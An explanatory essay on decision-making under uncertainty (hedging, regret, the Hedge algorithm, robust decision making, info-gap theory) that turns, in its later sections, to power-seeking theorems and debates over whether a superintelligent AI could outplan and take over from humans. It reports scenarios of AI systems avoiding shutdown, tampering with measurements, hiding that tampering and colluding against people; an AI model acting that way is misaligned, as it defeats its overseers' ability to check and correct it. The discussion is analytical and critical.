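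A broom is easier to balance than a pencil because its tilt grows more slowly. People take about a fifth of a second to react to what they see. In that time a falling broom's tilt roughly doubles, while a pencil's grows about sevenfold. Thinking harder doesn't help, but a fast camera and motor would, because they react sooner.

Fast reactions can sometimes replace prediction. Masatoshi Ishikawa's laboratory at the University of Tokyo built a robot that always wins at rock-paper-scissors. It films the human's hand, recognises the shape as it forms and makes the winning shape within milliseconds, so it doesn't need to predict the human's move.

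A controller may also be too weak to stop an error from growing, even with a perfect forecast. If it can change the error by at most 1 mm per step, it can recover only from errors below 0.25 mm, because growth adds four times the error at each step. An error of 0.2 mm grows to 1 mm, and the controller cancels it. An error of 0.3 mm grows to 1.5 mm, and the correction leaves 0.5 mm. After the next two steps, the error is 1.5 mm and then 6.5 mm.

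AI Impacts says that people can partly control the weather, for instance by seeding clouds, but would have to adjust what they do every day as new uncertainties grow. Delay also limits weather control, and cloud seeding is very weak compared with a storm. Evacuating people may be far easier than diverting the storm.

A fast and powerful controller can also fail because it observes the system poorly. With two bits per step in the example above, the uncertainty grows by a quarter at each step and is more than nine times as large after ten. More bits don't help if they describe the wrong thing. For example, a pinball player who knows the ball's speed to ten decimal places but not its direction can't aim a shot.

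### Ashby's law of requisite variety

A controller also needs enough different responses. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby showed that a controller with R available responses to D possible disturbances must leave at least D/R distinct outcomes possible. This holds if different disturbances always lead to different outcomes when the response is the same.

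With ten responses to 1,000 disturbances, a controller can't reduce the number of possible outcomes below 100. Any policy must assign the same response to at least 100 of the disturbances, and under Ashby's condition those disturbances all produce different outcomes.

The condition is essential because one response can often handle many disturbances. Rain can fall on a café in countless patterns of drops, but one awning keeps the customers dry in nearly all of them. If each response can give the same outcome for up to 100 disturbances, ten responses may be enough to reduce 1,000 disturbances to one outcome. A planner with few responses should look for ones like the awning, which work even if nobody identifies the exact disturbance.

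The number of remaining outcomes also doesn't measure how good they are, since a hundred outcomes may all be profitable and a single remaining one may be a disaster.

### Steering and hedging

A planner can deal with a bad outcome by steering, which means acting to prevent it, or by hedging, which means arranging the payoffs so that the outcome is acceptable if it occurs. The trader's storm insurance is a hedge. Suppose the trader could instead build a sea wall for the same price of 1.

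| Plan | Dry summer | Wet summer, no damage | Wet summer, storm wrecks the pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Café with no protection | +5 | +3 | −7 |
| Café with a sea wall | +4 | +2 | −8 |
| Café with insurance | +4 | +2 | +2 |

The wall stops most storms from causing the outcome in the last column, but if the sea gets past it, the trader loses 8, which is worse than having no wall. Insurance changes the −7 to +2 but doesn't stop any storm.

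Only hedging makes a plan literally profit from every outcome. Xanatos hedges when he arranges to gain something even if he is defeated. A pinball expert steers the ball but gains nothing when it finally falls between the flippers.

Steering a system can still guarantee a profit against every disturbance on a list. If the wall is certain to stop every storm on the trader's list, the café makes money whichever one comes, just as a player who follows the rule for Nim wins against every legal reply. The guarantee depends on the trader's control over the sea, and it fails once a storm is too strong for the wall.

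Hedging works only if somebody will sell the insurance at a price that leaves the café a profit, and can pay after the storm. If nobody will, steering may be the only choice. Steering can also make hedging cheaper, because an insurer may charge less for a café behind a wall. A trader with both a wall and insurance loses money only if the wall fails and the insurer can't pay. But a storm strong enough to break the wall might also wreck the whole coast and bankrupt the insurer.

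## Weaker guarantees that real plans can have

If nobody will insure the café and a storm could break the sea wall, the trader can't guarantee a gain. Some plans are still safer than others, but "safe" has several meanings, and the safest plan in one sense may be the worst in another.

### Four ways to choose

Suppose the trader has signed a lease for the summer and can't get out of it. Payoffs are again in thousands of dollars.

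| Action | Hot summer | Warm summer | Cool summer | Stormy summer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell ice cream | +14 | +6 | −5 | −9 |
| Run a mixed stall | +8 | +2 | −2 | −4 |
| Sell souvenirs | +1 | +1 | +1 | −7 |
| Sublet the pitch | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Every action loses money in a stormy summer, so no combination of them guarantees a gain. The trader can look for a weaker property instead. Here are four, starting with the closest to a guaranteed gain:

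- **Limited loss.** The payoff never falls below a stated floor. The maximin rule, which the statistician Abraham Wald made famous, picks the action with the best worst payoff. If the floor is above the baseline, this is a guaranteed gain.
- **Low regret.** In every outcome, the payoff is close to the best that any alternative would have paid.
- **Acceptable results in many scenarios.** The payoff meets a stated target in as many of the listed outcomes as possible.
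- **High expected value.** The payoff is good on average, though it may be terrible in some outcomes.

Each property favours a different action. The last column assumes that the four summers are equally likely.

| Action | Worst payoff | Largest regret | Summers without a loss | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell ice cream | −9 | 8 | 2 | +1.5 |
| Run a mixed stall | −4 | 6 | 2 | +1 |
| Sell souvenirs | −7 | 13 | 3 | −1 |
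| Sublet the pitch | −1 | 15 | 0 | −1 |

Subletting has the smallest worst-case loss, although it loses money in every summer. It makes sense for a trader who would go bankrupt after losing 4. A trader with many pitches in different climates can absorb a few bad summers and may prefer ice cream for its higher average. But if the chance of a hot summer falls below about 18 percent and the other three summers remain equally likely, the mixed stall has the better average.

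The trader can calculate regret without probabilities, but it depends on which alternatives are available. Suppose the trader could also sell umbrellas, for payoffs of −6, −6, +2 and +12. Their largest regret is 20, so a trader who wants low regret won't sell them. But having the option raises the mixed stall's largest regret to 16, so the trader switches from the mixed stall to subletting, which now has the lowest, at 15.

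The share of outcomes that are acceptable depends on the target and on how the planner divides up the possibilities. If a loss of up to 5 is acceptable, the mixed stall meets the target in all four summers and souvenirs meet it in only three. If the trader lists three kinds of storm instead of one, souvenirs avoid a loss in half of the listed summers instead of three quarters, even though the weather is the same.

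### Paying to keep options open

A planner can sometimes recover a guaranteed gain by waiting. Suppose a council will build a ferry terminal at site A or site B, and a trader wants a shop beside it. The landlords will hold both sites until the council decides, for a total fee of 1.

| Plan | Terminal at A | Terminal at B |
|---|---|---|
| Take site A now | +10 | −6 |
| Take site B now | −6 | +5 |
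| Hold both sites, then choose | +9 | +4 |

Economists call this kind of right a real option, by analogy with options on shares. The buyer of a straddle loses money if the share price does not change, but this trader gains wherever the terminal is built.

If the trader could divide the investment, putting about 41 percent into site A and the rest into site B would also guarantee a gain, but only about 0.5. A trader who waits gains at least 4 because they never pay for the wrong site.

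If holding the sites costs c, the trader ends up with 10 − c or 5 − c. A gain is guaranteed only if c is below 5. If c is above 5, the trader loses money when the terminal goes to B, but waiting may still be the best choice on average. With even odds, taking site A now earns 2 on average and waiting earns 7.5 − c, so waiting is better as long as c is below 5.5.

At a fee of 1, waiting has the best average if the chance of A is between about 6 and 91 percent. A trader who is 95 percent sure of A would do better on average by taking site A at once, but would give up the guarantee.

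The information also has to arrive in time. If the landlords' offer expires before the council decides, the trader has paid 1 and still has to guess, so choosing A yields 9 or −7. A short delay may do less damage. If rivals open first and halve the shop's earnings, the trader still makes 4 or 1.5.

Finally, someone else may charge the full value of waiting. Landlords who know the trader's payoffs and think the odds are even can ask for almost 5.5. The trader then has little reason to prefer waiting over taking site A, and loses about 0.5 if the terminal goes to B.

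### The Hedge algorithm

A planner who makes the same kind of decision many times can learn which strategies work. *Hedge and Exp3 for sequential decision-making* (Cesari and Cesa-Bianchi, 2025) gives the example of choosing when to invest in a stock whose price rises or falls each day. The investor may later discover that a decision was poor but can't change it.

If nobody knows the probabilities, it is hard to say what a good result would be. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi note in *Prediction, Learning, and Games* that one can't define risk without a probability model. One solution is to compare the planner's total loss over all T rounds with that of the best of N given strategies. The difference is the planner's regret.

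The Hedge algorithm keeps this regret low. Suppose each strategy's loss in a round is between 0 and 1.

1. Give every strategy a weight of 1.
2. In each round, divide the stake among the strategies in proportion to their weights. If the stake is indivisible, pick one strategy at random with those proportions as probabilities.
3. Observe how much every strategy lost, including those not picked.
4. Multiply each strategy's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a positive number called the learning rate. Then return to step 2.

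For example, suppose there are two strategies and η is 0.5. If one loses 0 and the other loses 1, their weights become 1 and 0.61, so the better one gets 62 percent of the next stake. If the same losses occur again, its share rises to 73 percent.

Let L be Hedge's total loss (or its average total loss, if it picks at random) and let L* be the best strategy's total loss.

- At the end, the best strategy has a weight of e^(−ηL*), so the total weight is at least that much.
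- The total weight starts at N. An inequality called Hoeffding's lemma shows that after T rounds it is at most N × e^(−ηL + η²T/8).
- Combining these limits and taking logarithms gives L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

A low learning rate makes the first term large because Hedge is slow to abandon bad strategies. A high one makes the second term large because Hedge overreacts to single rounds. The best balance is η = √(8 ln N / T), which gives

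regret ≤ √((T/2) ln N).

For 100 strategies and 10,000 rounds, the limit on total regret is about 152, which averages 1.5 percent of the largest possible loss per round. With a million strategies, the limit rises only to about 263. Quadrupling the number of rounds would double the limit on total regret but halve the average per round.

The bound holds for every sequence of losses. If Hedge picks at random, the bound applies to its average loss, and there is at most a 1 percent chance that its actual loss exceeds the bound by more than 152.

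No algorithm could do much better against every sequence. Suppose a separate coin toss decides whether each strategy loses 0 or 1 in each round. Any algorithm then loses 5,000 on average over 10,000 rounds, but the luckiest of 100 strategies loses about 125 less, so the algorithm's regret averages about 125.

Hedge guarantees a result close to that of the best strategy, but the best strategy may be bad. If it loses 0.9 per round, Hedge may lose as much as 9,152 in total. The planner can limit the loss by including a strategy of doing nothing. Suppose payoffs range from −0.5 to +0.5 per round and doing nothing always pays 0. The same bound then limits Hedge's total loss to 152. Hedge still isn't guaranteed a gain, but it can earn almost as much as the best strategy.

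Hedge also requires the results of every strategy, including those the planner didn't pick. If the planner sees only the result of the strategy it picked, a variant called Exp3 can estimate the others, but its standard bound, √(2TN ln N), is about 3,035 in this example. That is 30 percent per round, which is far too much for most purposes.

### When opponents remember

Hedge's regret compares the strategies on the losses that actually occurred. This comparison is fair when the uncertainty is about the weather, but an opponent might have acted differently if the planner had.

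Suppose two cafés set their prices each week. The table gives the trader's loss compared with an ideal week.

| Trader's price | Rival charges a high price | Rival charges a low price |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Low | 0.2 | 0.8 |

A low price reduces the trader's loss by 0.2 that week whatever the rival charges, so a trader using Hedge soon charges low prices almost every time. If the rival always copies the trader's price from the week before, the rival then charges low prices too, and the trader loses 0.8 a week instead of the 0.4 they would lose by always charging high prices.

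Hedge's regret is calculated against the low prices that the rival actually charged, so the high price appears to lose 1.0 a week and the mistake doesn't show up. The regret bound still holds, but it compares Hedge with an outcome that would never have happened.

A better measure would compare Hedge's results with those each strategy would have produced, including the effects of the rival's reactions. No algorithm can keep this kind of regret low against every opponent, because an opponent might punish one early move forever. If the opponent remembers only a few rounds, the planner can try each strategy for a long stretch and compare the results. The trader would then discover that high prices work better, but would learn more slowly.

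### Robust decision making on the Colorado River

Hedge learns from repeated decisions, but a government can't build a dam repeatedly to learn which version works best. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, developed robust decision making for choices like this. The method is meant for deep uncertainty, which *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022) describes as a situation where nobody can determine how likely future conditions are, goals conflict, and the results of decisions are unpredictable.

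The method works roughly as follows:

1. Planners list their goals, their options and the facts they are unsure about.
2. A computer simulates each strategy in a large number of different futures.
3. Analysts look for the conditions that separate the futures in which a strategy meets its goals from those in which it fails.
4. Planners change the strategy to deal with those conditions and test it again.

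*Iterative Steps of Robust Decision Making* contrasts this with looking for the strategy that does best on average. It says that robust strategies usually combine early investments with "signposts to monitor" and investments that planners defer until needed. The souvenir seller, for example, fails only in stormy summers, so a better strategy might be a policy that responds to the forecast instead of a fixed plan: sell souvenirs and, if the spring forecast is bad, buy insurance.

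In 2012 the US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs large dams in the American West, used the method to study the next 50 years of the Colorado River. Groves, Fischbach and colleagues at RAND identified the conditions in which the river system would fail and compared combinations of remedies, such as saving, reusing and desalinating water.

Lake Mead, the main reservoir on the lower river, was vulnerable if the river's long-run flow fell below about 15 million acre-feet a year (an acre-foot is about 1,200 cubic metres), roughly its average over the previous century, and the river also had an eight-year drought averaging less than 13 million. The upper states risked missing their deliveries downstream only in drier conditions, with a long-run flow below about 14 million and an eight-year drought averaging about 11 million or less. The portfolios made failures less common in the simulations, but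 none eliminated them.

From these results, planners knew what to watch for without having to agree on a climate forecast. The drought continued, and in 2021 the federal government declared the first official shortage on the lower river. Knowing the conditions in which a system will fail doesn't prevent them, and the states still had to agree on who would use less water.

The method also can't give the probability that a strategy will succeed. A strategy that succeeds in 90 percent of the simulations doesn't necessarily have a 90 percent chance of success, because the analysts chose how many dry futures to include. But according to a profile of Lempert in Scientia (2018), the method borrows from red-teaming, in which people deliberately look for a plan's weaknesses. The method's main strength is probably that it shows planners where a strategy fails, which an average would hide.

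### How wrong can an estimate be?

Info-gap theory, which the Israeli engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed, starts from the planner's best estimate and asks how wrong it can be before the plan misses its target. If ŝ is the estimate and r is the lowest acceptable payoff, the robustness of action a is

the largest α such that u(a, s) ≥ r for every s within a distance α of ŝ.

Suppose a farmer estimates that there will be 100 mm of rain. Wheat gives an acceptable harvest with 70 to 130 mm and rice with 85 to 600 mm (these limits are invented). Wheat can therefore tolerate an error of 30 mm in either direction, but rice can tolerate a shortfall of only 15 mm. A farmer using info-gap theory would choose wheat.

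This is sensible if the estimate is good. But suppose the farmer has just arrived, has no rainfall records and thinks anything up to 1,000 mm is possible. Rice then succeeds over a range of 515 mm and wheat over only 60 mm. Wheat still ranks higher under info-gap theory, because the ranking depends only on the distance from the estimate to the nearest failure in either direction.

Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, has made this criticism for years. Sniedovich (2009) argues that info-gap robustness is local, meaning it tests a plan only around the estimate, and so can't deal properly with severe uncertainty. On his website, *Debunking Info-Gap decision theory*, he calls using it with a poor estimate and a vast range of possibilities a recipe for "Voodoo decision-making".

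Sniedovich also denies that the theory is new. In *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory*, he shows that its robustness model is a simple case of Wald's maximin and matches the "radius of stability", an older measure of how much a system can change before it fails. In maximin terms, the farmer names a margin of error and an opponent then picks the worst rainfall within it. The farmer's score is the margin if the harvest is acceptable and zero if it isn't, so maximising the worst score gives the info-gap answer.

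Some users had similar doubts. Gelman (2009) published a letter from a researcher who had written papers using info-gap theory and had come to suspect that it was a variant of existing methods. Ben-Haim defends his method on the grounds that, unlike ordinary maximin, it doesn't require the planner to know the worst case in advance. This is convenient in practice, but it doesn't resolve the objection about rice and wheat. A planner with a poor estimate needs to test plans across the whole range, which is the aim of robust decision making.

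### Do most goals favour keeping options open?

The methods so far assume that the planner's goal is known and the outcome is uncertain. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, instead hold the environment fixed and ask which actions would be best for most of the goals an agent might have.

The model environment is a Markov decision process with finitely many states. A reward function, which gives each state a number, represents the agent's goal. Suppose an agent cares only about its long-run average reward. It can either switch itself off permanently, which leads to a single state, or enter a room with three states and stay in whichever one it chooses.

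Four different rewards can be assigned to the four states in 24 orders. The highest reward is in the room in 18 of them, so staying on is best for three quarters of these reward functions. If the room had 99 states instead of three, the share would be 99 percent.

The general proof starts with any reward function that makes switching off the best choice, and swaps the reward for being off with the reward for one of the states in the room. The new function makes entering the room the best choice. Different functions remain different after the swap, so entering the room is best under at least as many functions as switching off is. When Turner and colleagues say "most", they mean that among all the ways of rearranging a set of rewards, at least as many make one action best as make the other best.

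They define an agent's power in a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here R(s) is the reward in the current state, and V*(s, γ) is the total reward the best policy earns from there. The discount rate γ determines how much later rewards count, and E is the average over possible reward functions. If each reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, an agent that is permanently off has a power of 1/2, and one that can choose freely between two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random rewards.

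Turner and colleagues prove two main results about actions. The first holds for any discount rate, but it requires the futures that follow one action to contain a relabelled copy of those that follow the other, and the agent to have no other way of reaching those futures. The second compares only the states where the agent ends up in the long run. It therefore applies to more environments, but it covers only agents that maximise average reward. It implies, for example, that most reward functions favour staying alive in *Pac-Man*, even though few resemble the game's real score.

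The proofs assume an agent that follows an optimal policy and can see the state of its environment. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that most real tasks don't meet these conditions. They also describe an environment in which gaining power is a detour for most reward functions. They conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

The sequel by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), drops the assumption that agents follow optimal policies. It requires only that changing a goal or another setting can redirect the agent's choices from one set of outcomes to another. This covers some agents that settle for a good enough result. On his website, turntrout, Turner now calls the focus on optimal policies "misleading" for thinking about AI safety, partly because an AI system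 trained with rewards need not make reward its goal.

### What the theorem leaves out

Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental divergence*, agrees that an agent with random goals is more likely to make some choices than others. Suppose such an agent is offered ten prizes, one a day, and the game ends when it takes one. The first prize is its favourite only 10 percent of the time, so it will probably wait. Gallow also finds that such an agent is more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance and, in many decisions, actions that keep its goals the same.

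But a preference for more choices doesn't necessarily lead an agent to protect itself. Gallow imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which offers the same choice again if the agent survives. More possible plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so an agent with random goals is more likely to play roulette. Having more options can also have drawbacks, such as the time it takes to compare them or resentment from those who have fewer.

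In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects to the theorem's counting of rearranged goals. He gives a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. If he adds blackmail and murder to the list, most rearrangements favour a crime, yet he is no more likely to commit one. An agent's likely behaviour depends on how it acquires its goals, which the theorem doesn't model.

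In Thorstad's related "Dreamland" example, engineers replace the single "off" state with a huge network of states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. The network contains more options than the room, so the theorem implies that most reward functions favour Dreamland. If agents would really go there, engineers have an easy way to stop them. But if a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as one, the number of states is not a good guide to its behaviour. The trader had the same problem when listing three kinds of storm instead of one.

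These objections don't refute the proof, but they make it less useful for prediction. Turner and colleagues partly anticipated them, noting that designers usually try to choose good reward functions but may find it hard. Predicting what a particular agent will do requires evidence about the goals its training is likely to produce.

Thorstad also distinguishes three claims: that power would help an agent, that the agent will seek power, and that it will seek enough to disempower humanity. Even the second doesn't follow from the first. Gallow uses himself as an example. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money.

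### Many goals or many outcomes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described some aims, such as acquiring resources, as useful for "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Something can have one of these properties without the other. A deposit on site A helps whether someone wants to open a bookshop, a bakery or a bicycle shop, but only if the ferry terminal is built there. A rack of postcards earns money in any weather, but it doesn't help somebody who wants to open a diving school.

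Turner and colleagues' theorem is about how many goals an action serves in a given environment. But a planner who wants protection against uncertainty needs an action that serves one particular goal in many outcomes. Holding both sites does this for the trader, and would even if nobody else wanted a shop by the ferry.

Whether a plan serves many goals matters to a planner whose goals may change, or to somebody trying to predict an agent whose goals are unknown. If the goal is already clear, a plan's usefulness for other goals can be a poor reason to choose it. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Resources and better technology would be useful for many other goals, but stopping to acquire them would only delay the milk.

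## Whether a superintelligent planner could do better

A simple goal, such as fetching milk quickly, requires little strategy. For harder goals, such as driving every rival out of an industry or taking power from a government, people disagree about how much superintelligence would help. Some expect a superintelligence to outplan humans as easily as a chess engine beats them at chess. Others think the world is too unpredictable for that.

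Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* is a standard source for the view that a superintelligent planner could do much better. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of one chapter, Bostrom lists several "superpowers" that would be especially useful to an AI trying to take control of the world. One is strategizing, or achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition. An AI might not need all of them at the start, because it can use one skill to develop others. For example, an AI good at AI research might be able to give itself social skills.

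### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the Harry Potter story with the Rule of Three, is also a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. In *Belief in Intelligence*, he explains how one can expect a stronger planner to win without knowing what moves it will make. If Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, plays a weaker grandmaster, Yudkowsky can't predict either player's moves. In any position, he would guess the same move whichever of them was playing. But he can predict that Kasparov will win.

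He compares this to a friend driving a passenger to the airport in a city the passenger doesn't know. The passenger can't predict a single turn but is confident of arriving. The passenger only has to know that the friend wants to get there, plans well enough and knows the roads.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates the idea with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov in 1997. Suppose you assign a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible moves, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those probabilities. Your predictions for the next move are the same for both programs. But a move you thought unlikely is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, whereas if Deep Blue makes it, the program has probably found something you missed, and you should expect to lose sooner.

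This is a good reply to anyone who says that a superintelligence couldn't win because nobody can describe how it would, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence would win. We expect Kasparov to win because he has won many games under the same rules, and no superintelligence has a record in politics or war. Even an excellent driver will miss the flight if a flood has closed every road. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay compares the argument to predicting a room's temperature from its thermostat setting without predicting when the heating will come on, but that prediction also fails if the night is too cold for the heater.

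Arbital accepts that the argument can fail in a simple, closed setting where people already know the best play. For example, an adult who knows noughts and crosses can draw against any superintelligence. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) adds that a novice can't imagine every move a chess program might make, but knows it won't knock over the board. A superintelligence with money, internet access and people willing to work for it would have many more kinds of move, and nobody has a list of them.

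### Barak and Edelman's argument

In a 2022 essay, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman wrote that they expected AI to surpass humans in many fields, including software engineering and hacking, but doubted that it would have a large advantage in long-term strategy.

They call a goal short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits, as they can with a bridge design or a program that has to pass certain tests. A long-term goal requires a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until someone has carried it out, such as a plan to maximise a company's value over ten years. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

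1. Powerful AI systems with long-term goals may one day exist. Barak and Edelman grant this for the sake of argument.
2. By then, humans will have powerful short-term AI to help them. To take control, a long-term AI would have to defeat humans with that help.
3. The further ahead anyone tries to predict, the less a sophisticated method gains over a simple rule of thumb. Beyond some horizon it gains nothing.
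4. Greater intelligence therefore brings diminishing returns in long-term strategy.
5. Most of AI's power will come from short-term work, which humans can also use.
6. So a long-term AI probably won't have an overwhelming advantage over humans with short-term AI.

Barak and Edelman imagine a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers competing against a firm run entirely by AI. An AI adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share. The human chief executive can understand the reason and check whether market share rises. An AI chief executive might follow a strategy that it could justify only with an enormous tree of moves and countermoves, and the board would have to trust it blindly. Barak and Edelman think such strategies are much less useful in business than in chess, because business is less predictable.

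Barak and Edelman support the fifth step partly with an argument about training. If an AI gets a reward only at the end of a long chain of steps, it will rarely earn one, so it has very little to learn from. They therefore expect developers to train powerful systems mainly on short tasks with quick feedback. They also think engineers may be able to extract useful short-term parts from a long-term AI.

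Long tasks have turned out to be easier to learn than this argument suggests. AI agents have since progressed from tasks that take people a few minutes to tasks that take them many hours. But most of that progress is in software with automatic tests, which Barak and Edelman count as a short-term goal, so it is weaker evidence about strategy.

The argument is weakest where it moves from prediction to strategy. A planner can do well over ten years without predicting ten years ahead. Suppose one trader's business grows by 1 percent a month and a cleverer rival's by 2 percent, and neither can predict anything beyond the next month. After ten years, the first business is 3.3 times its original size and the rival's is 10.8 times. The rival gained this advantage through short-term decisions, much as pinball experts score by making shots they can control.

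### Do chief executives need to be clever?

Barak and Edelman also offer evidence from human careers, citing figures from Dal Bó and colleagues on how Swedish men in various occupations scored on the army's entrance tests. The scores below are in standard deviations above the average for all men tested. About 16 percent of people score more than one standard deviation above average, and about 0.1 percent more than three.

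| Occupation | Test score | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |

Heads of large firms earn three times as much as doctors but score lower on cognitive tests. Barak and Edelman argue that if leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, chief executives would come from the top 0.1 percent of scorers.

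Several commenters replied that this doesn't follow if leaders also need other qualities. If success depends equally on twelve unrelated traits, including intelligence, charisma and luck, a person whose total is three standard deviations above average is typically only 3/√12 ≈ 0.87 standard deviations above average in each trait. That is almost exactly the score of the large-firm executives, even though every extra point of intelligence in this model helps as much as the last.

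Someone average in the other eleven traits would need an intelligence score 10.4 standard deviations above average to reach the same total. No human has such a score, but an AI might have something comparable. The model can't show that this would make the AI a good chief executive, because it assumes that extra intelligence keeps helping at the same rate. The Swedish averages are compatible with that assumption.

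*Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, a study of the same Swedish data that one commenter pointed to, found that test scores also rise steadily with the logarithm of a firm's assets and of its chief executive's pay, though the effect is not very large. Barak and Edelman's argument gives no reason to expect higher scores at large firms, because the heads of those firms coordinate more people, which is one of the things they say makes a job long-term.

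None of these comparisons shows how much a cleverer chief executive would improve a firm. Medical schools select students largely by their grades, which raises doctors' scores whether or not the job requires high scores. Boards of large firms may likewise prefer candidates with good degrees. Edelman conceded in the discussion that the point about chief executives might be the weakest in the essay. The authors also accepted that things might be different for an intelligence far beyond the human range, but said there was no evidence that they would be.

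### Does an AI need a long-term advantage?

Other commenters argued that an AI could win without being much better at long-term planning. One said that you often need to be only one step ahead of an adversary. Diminishing returns limit how much further ahead a better planner can predict, but a small advantage can decide a contest. If two traders want the pitch beside a new ferry terminal, the one who works out the terminal's location a day earlier gets the pitch.

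Another commenter said that an AI with no advantage in long-term planning would choose short plans that use the skills it does have, such as breaking into computer networks. Barak and Edelman agree that AI will be very good at hacking, but expect defenders to use it too. Attackers would still look for flaws and defenders would still repair them, and neither side would necessarily gain from the change. This is plausible if both sides have similar tools, but less reassuring if the attacker's tools are much better or defenders take weeks to install a repair.

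Vanessa Kosoy, an AI safety researcher, objected to the argument from chaos. A pinball can't leave its table, but technology and wealth can keep growing for a very long time, and a planner can aim for growth without predicting the details. Barak replied that a simple rule can usually capture the predictable part of such a trend, and that the rest is noise. That may be true of forecasting economic growth from outside, but inventing a new engine changes the trend, and people can't do that by following a simple rule.

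They also disagreed about persuasion. Barak and Edelman pointed out that human intelligence is little help in getting a dog to give up a bone. A commenter replied that he was clearly better at it than another dog would be, because he could distract the dog or offer it something it wanted more. His intelligence gave him more responses to choose from, though it didn't guarantee that any of them would work.

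Barak and Edelman's comparison assumes that the humans' AI assistants stay on the human side, and the most serious objection is that they might not. A commenter described how this could happen. A company that wants good software will judge an AI by results, such as what users say after release, because that works better than reading the code. But an AI trained this way may learn to interfere with the measurements, and if the company punishes the interference it catches, the AI may learn to hide the rest. If enough assistants had goals of their own and could all achieve them by cooperating, the contest would be between the AI systems and everyone else.

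Edelman answered that hiding tampering perfectly would be very hard even for a superhuman AI. He expected people to discover some failures, which would hurt the companies responsible and give them a reason to fix the problem. The commenter agreed that companies would notice some failures, but feared they would train away only the visible ones. This disagreement is about how well people can check AI systems, and diminishing returns to long-term planning don't settle it.

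### Regularities nobody has used yet

A forum post quoted earlier, on chaos and the upright pendulum, accepts that chaos limits prediction and asks whether humans have already found all the useful patterns in the world. If they have, even a superintelligence would be unable to predict the things we can't; otherwise, it could find patterns we missed and use them to plan.

The post argues that nobody has shown the patterns to be exhausted, and that showing it would be difficult. Anyone arguing that humans have found everything useful would have to allow for the scientific progress that most people still expect from humans, and rule out every way of avoiding or controlling a chaotic system. Without such an argument, the post says, there is no good reason to be confident that little remains to be found.

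The recent gains from machine learning in weather forecasting support this, since people had already studied the atmosphere for centuries.

But the post's argument doesn't establish its opening claim, that the limits of chaos don't prevent a superintelligence from "outsmarting humanity and taking over". Many undiscovered patterns may be useless in a conflict. A pattern in eel migration, for example, wouldn't help anyone capture a government. Some patterns may take years of experiments to find, so thinking faster would help only a little. Others may disappear once someone exploits them, as a gap between two bookmakers' odds does. The post gives reason to doubt that a superintelligence would be weak, but it doesn't estimate how strong one would be.

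A superintelligence could also look for plans that require less prediction. A reader of The Intrinsic Perspective, a newsletter by the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, pointed out that you don't need a weather forecast if your plan works in any weather. The trader's café works this way in ordinary summers. A more intelligent planner would probably find more plans of this kind, but if every plan loses on average under the same set of probabilities, the theorem of the alternative rules out a guaranteed gain for any planner.

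Pilditch (2024), in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, distinguishes the best possible reasoning from reasoning that is only better than a human's. He argues that multiplying possibilities and deep uncertainty limit how well any reasoner can perform. He saw no evidence in 2024 that AI reasoned better than humans about large, uncertain problems, but thought it could. A planner can beat a human even if both are far below the limit.

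### Chess engines that start a piece down

Games let researchers measure how much skill can make up for a lack of resources. In odds chess, the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. Volunteers have trained versions of the free chess engine Leela Chess Zero to play humans at these odds.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes an event with prize money and anti-cheating measures. The humans had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move. Leela played at blitz speed on home computers, one of which ran up to twelve games at once. The table also includes Leela's results against some of the world's best grandmasters in blitz, where players have only a few minutes. A strong club player is rated about 2000, and most grandmasters are above 2400.

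| Leela starts without | Human opponents | Format | Leela's wins | Draws | Leela's losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rook | 17 players, average rating 2166 | Slow | 18 | 8 | 5 |
| Two knights | Mostly juniors | Slow | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| A knight | An international master and a player rated 2081 | Slow | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A rook | Top-50 grandmasters, average rating 2714 | Blitz | 39 | 11 | 9 |

Beating Leela was hard even with an extra rook, which is a huge advantage. No player who scored below 97 percent on a chess website's accuracy measure beat Leela, and some players who scored 90 to 92 percent lost.

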